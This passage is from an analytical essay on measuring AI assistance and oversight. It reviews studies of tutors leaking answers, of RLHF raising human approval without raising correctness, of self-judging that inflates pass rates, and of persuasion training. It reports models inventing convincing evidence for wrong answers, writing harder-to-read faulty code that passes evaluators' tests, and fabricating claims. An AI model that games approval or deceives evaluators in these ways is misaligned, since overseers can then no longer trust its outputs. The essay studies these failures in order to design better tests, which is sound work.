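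A tutor that rarely reveals the answer can still do the student's thinking by narrowing the problem until only a trivial step is left. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) gave AI tutors the solutions to 240 school mathematics problems and told the tutors not to reveal them. They instructed a simulated student to get the answer out of the tutor, but in its simplest version the student often followed the hints and solved the problem instead. With Qwen-32B as the tutor, the student produced the answer in 75% of conversations and the tutor stated it in 4%. With the tutor from ETH, the figures were 66% and 17%.

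The student could certainly have solved some of these problems alone. With a third tutor, it reached the answer on 78% of the easiest problems and 47% of the hardest. But a test that checked only whether the student produced the answer would count all of these problems as solved by the student, and a leak detector that checked only for stated answers would flag almost nothing.

Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, uses a wider definition. A tutor leaks if, without permission, it discloses the answer or the decisive calculation, or narrows the search so far that the learner no longer constructs the key step. This last kind of leak is hard to count. Three AI judges reviewed 599 responses from a Gemini 3.5 tutor. At least one judge flagged a leak in 392 responses, and at least two did in 181. In a smaller exploratory comparison with three human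 raters, a majority of the AI judges flagged only about 10% of the responses that most of the human raters considered leaks.

If the judge in the ETH experiment missed similar kinds of leaks, its penalty taught the tutor to avoid only the leaks that an AI judge notices. The measured leak rate depends heavily on the set-up. The untrained Qwen model leaked in 29.3% of dialogues at ETH in 2025, but in 93% when some of the same researchers tested it in 2026 with a different judge and protocol.

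People also give too much away, but apparently less often. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) classed 45.1% of AI interventions and 29.7% of human ones as strong narrowing or a near-solution. It found that the help did not reliably improve accuracy on new problems.

A coding agent could help an overseer with a planted flaw in the same way. It could ask her what the last line of the billing function returns and whether `refunded` appears in it, without saying that the function ignores refunds. She would then find the flaw and describe it in her own words. The hint was good teaching if she can now spot a missing rule in a different function, but her answer on this one doesn't show whether she can. Banning such hints outright reduces helpfulness. Kadir's strictest filter removed every leak that a majority of the AI judges had flagged, but it replaced 581 of the 599 responses, and the replacements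 were less helpful.

### Training that raised approval without correctness

An older, much-cited experiment did include human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on a signal that imitates human approval, makes the model more correct or only more convincing.

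The study used two tasks. In one, a model answered a two-option question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

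For the reading task, the researchers trained the model on two signals, one imitating judgments of answers and arguments in this kind of task and the other imitating the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong judgments | Wrong outputs accepted |
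|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific signal | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general signal | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. With the general signal, for example, the model answered about half the two-option questions correctly both before and after training. The last column shows the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct, for questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

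The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds compared with 540), so they were not getting lazy. When the researchers rewarded the model for actual correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often.

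In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original experiment's code and found that most of the reading task was impossible. The training software cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of examples the remaining text did not settle the question. The program that issued the rewards was never given the stories. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its reward could not depend on whether it did, so it could improve at little except persuasion. When the critics reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

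They then repeated the training with the general signal, using complete stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The earlier fall in accuracy must therefore have depended on something besides the missing text, perhaps the older model.

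Wen and colleagues replied to the critics that they had limited the information on purpose, because human evaluators who are short of time don't check a long text either. That is true of many overseers, but the original paper did not mention these limits and presented its training as standard practice. The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Their objections apply less to the programming result, although the software cut off around a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

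The experiment is still relevant to a common situation in oversight, where the judge can't see the evidence that would settle the question. An examiner who marks an overseer's explanation after reading only the agent's report is in that situation. But Wen and colleagues measured approval and didn't test comprehension. An assistant rewarded for approval has an incentive to hide flaws, whereas one rewarded when its user finds planted flaws has an incentive to point them out.

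### The same pattern with AI judges

Newer experiments have replaced the human evaluators with AI judges and found similar results. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and train on the ones it accepted. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's scores did not inflate.

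Zhou had deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by preventing it from reasoning at length. When the model could reason and was right about 84% of the time, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only 9 points, and it could not have been much larger because the judge can wrongly accept only wrong answers. More accurate assistants leave less room for such inflation. On a comprehension test, inflation is instead limited by the share of overseers who don't understand the code, which could even grow as assistants improve if overseers stop reading code that is nearly always right.

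Zhou also tested selection without any training. A model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the judge picked the one it rated highest. The gap between the share of programs the judge passed and the share that worked grew to 59 points, from 20 when a single program was taken at random. The chosen programs worked hardly more often (29% compared with 27%). A buyer who compares many assistants by their users' pass rates could likewise choose one whose users pass more often without understanding more.

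Rewarding persuasion itself produces cruder results. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained only on how far they shifted a listener's belief. In one set of cases with stubborn listeners, a model went from inventing about one claim per conversation to inventing more than six.

### When teaching is the cheapest way to a pass

An optimist could reply that the ETH tutor leaked answers because the test let it. If the student had to solve a different problem without the tutor's words, teaching might be the easiest way to raise the score. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried this. After the dialogue, the student faced a new version of the problem, with other numbers or another story, and could see only what it had written itself. The reward depended on how much of the possible improvement it had made:

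*gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) / (1 − solve rate before)*

A student that goes from 40% to 55% has made a quarter of the possible improvement, so its gain is 0.25. A tutor earned nothing for the gain if it said something false or handed over the solution.

With this test, telling students the solution no longer gave the tutor an advantage. Yet when the researchers removed the rule, the tutor handed over the solution in 61% of dialogues, compared with 31% with the rule in place. The student's gain was almost the same without the rule (0.23) as with it (0.25). Macina and colleagues conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". Teaching has to earn more reward than telling in order to replace it, so a test on which the two do equally well is not enough.

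The largest tutor also shows that training can produce good teaching. The share of its moves that asked the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8%, although the reward did not explicitly include justification. But the tutor stopped setting independent work altogether. Independent work helps students over many problems, and the reward covered only one, so training dropped teaching whose benefits would have come after the test.

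The student was again a language model, and the comparison with and without the rule rests on one training run of a small tutor per condition. Research on people suggests that AI tutors can teach, though not quickly. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) conclude that such tutors can improve human learning, depending on how they structure the teaching, how engaged the learners are and how researchers measure learning. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 schools, in which the AI tutor Khanmigo raised test scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Practice on the same company's website without generative AI had raised them by about 0.10.

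It also reports that students often just ask for the answer and learn less as a result. An overseer with ten changes to approve in a morning is tempted to do the same, and she may well prefer an assistant that gives her the answers. Teaching is therefore most likely to be the assistant's easiest way to get her to pass when the test uses new cases, she can't consult what the assistant said, the assistant is penalized for giving answers away, and she has time to learn.

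### Hidden tests and outside examiners

A company could also hide the test from the assistant and its developer. This helps against an assistant that deliberately aims at a pass, because current models can make good use of a marking scheme. Macina and colleagues gave several models the criteria by which a judge would mark their tutoring. The rigour score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 0.48 to 0.92 with no training. Aiming at these criteria did no harm because they described good teaching. If a model were given the answers to next week's quiz instead, the same ability would produce passes without understanding.

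Hiding the questions works less well against training. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model's programs passed unseen tests that evaluators wrote on the spot, because people tend to write similar simple tests. The model had learned from the reward what such tests usually look like. An examiner who always asks the same sorts of question reveals them through the results, even if she never publishes one. The questions have to vary in ways that the assistant can't predict from past passes and failures.

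An outside examiner has no sale to lose, unlike the investment firms that marked their own customers' quizzes, but it can still accept wrong answers if it has the same weaknesses as the signal that trained the assistant. Zhou had models from other companies judge the trained model's wrong answers. Google's Gemma accepted 92% of them, up from 76% before the training, and Meta's Llama accepted 57%, up from 48%. Even a panel that required three different models to agree accepted 55%.

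Making the judge work out its own answer first did help. A judge told to recalculate and check still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, but one that had to write down its own answer before comparing accepted 1.2%. This requires a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, the smallest judge became slightly easier to fool when it answered first, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. A human examiner could likewise work out what the billing function returns for a full refund before she hears the overseer's explanation or reads the agent's report.

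An examiner can also hear from a second assistant that argues against the first. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that judges who heard only one side erred mostly by accepting wrong answers, which accounted for at least 70% of their errors in 14 of the 20 settings it reviewed.

### Keeping results out of training

If the trouble comes from rewarding passes, the developer could measure passes without training on them. Zhou's experiment depended on a measure kept out of training. Neither the judging nor the training used the correct answers, so checking against them could show that accuracy had stayed flat while the pass rate rose sharply. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues likewise kept their second leak judge and their score for teaching quality out of the reward. Without those two measures, the tutor that leaked in almost 90% of dialogues would have looked like the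 best one they trained.

Developers also have to keep quiz results out of selection. If a company trains 20 versions of an agent without using quiz results, then releases the one whose users pass most often, the results have still shaped the agent. Quiz results can also influence training through customer ratings. Engineers who get through the quiz quickly may give the agent five stars, and a developer that trains on those ratings is partly training on passes.

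Developers need some measure of learning to build an assistant that teaches, so a company could let them use the results of everyday quizzes and set aside a smaller number of supervised tests. The supervised results would go only to people who neither build nor choose the assistant. If the everyday pass rate rose from 66% to 86% while the supervised rate stayed at 66%, those people would know something was wrong. With about 100 people in the supervised test, chance would usually move its result by less than 10 points, so it would be unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

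The supervisors also need the power to stop a release. Developers could keep submitting versions that are no better until one passes by luck, like investors retaking a quiz. The supervisors would therefore have to limit attempts or require evidence that the developers had found and fixed the cause of the failure. These measures don't stop an assistant that already knows the quiz questions from helping its user pass because she asked it to.

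### Testing later, without the assistant

The last reply is to test the overseer again after some time, on a new case and with the assistant switched off. Hints and borrowed answers then help little, however the assistant came to provide them. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues regard a delayed test of whether students can transfer what they learned as the true measure of learning, but they did not have one. Macina and colleagues hid the tutor's words and changed the problem, but gave their test immediately after the dialogue. Adak and colleagues found that evidence on transfer and delayed retention is also limited in research on human learners.

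Engineers will forget some of what they learn, so the company could randomly assign them to two assistants, or to an assistant and the plain code, and test both groups after the same interval. If the first assistant's users pass the immediate quiz more often but do no better a month later, the assistant probably coached them for the quiz. They may instead have understood the code and then forgotten it, so the engineers should also take a supervised test on a new case on the first day.

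However it is designed, a delayed test can't prevent the harm a mistaken approval does in the meantime. The billing function went into use the day the engineer approved it, and a test a month later can't undo the wrong charges. The company can use the results to decide which assistant to keep and which past approvals to check again. If it also rewards assistants for those results, they will start to prepare people for the delayed test, and the company will have to keep changing its cases.
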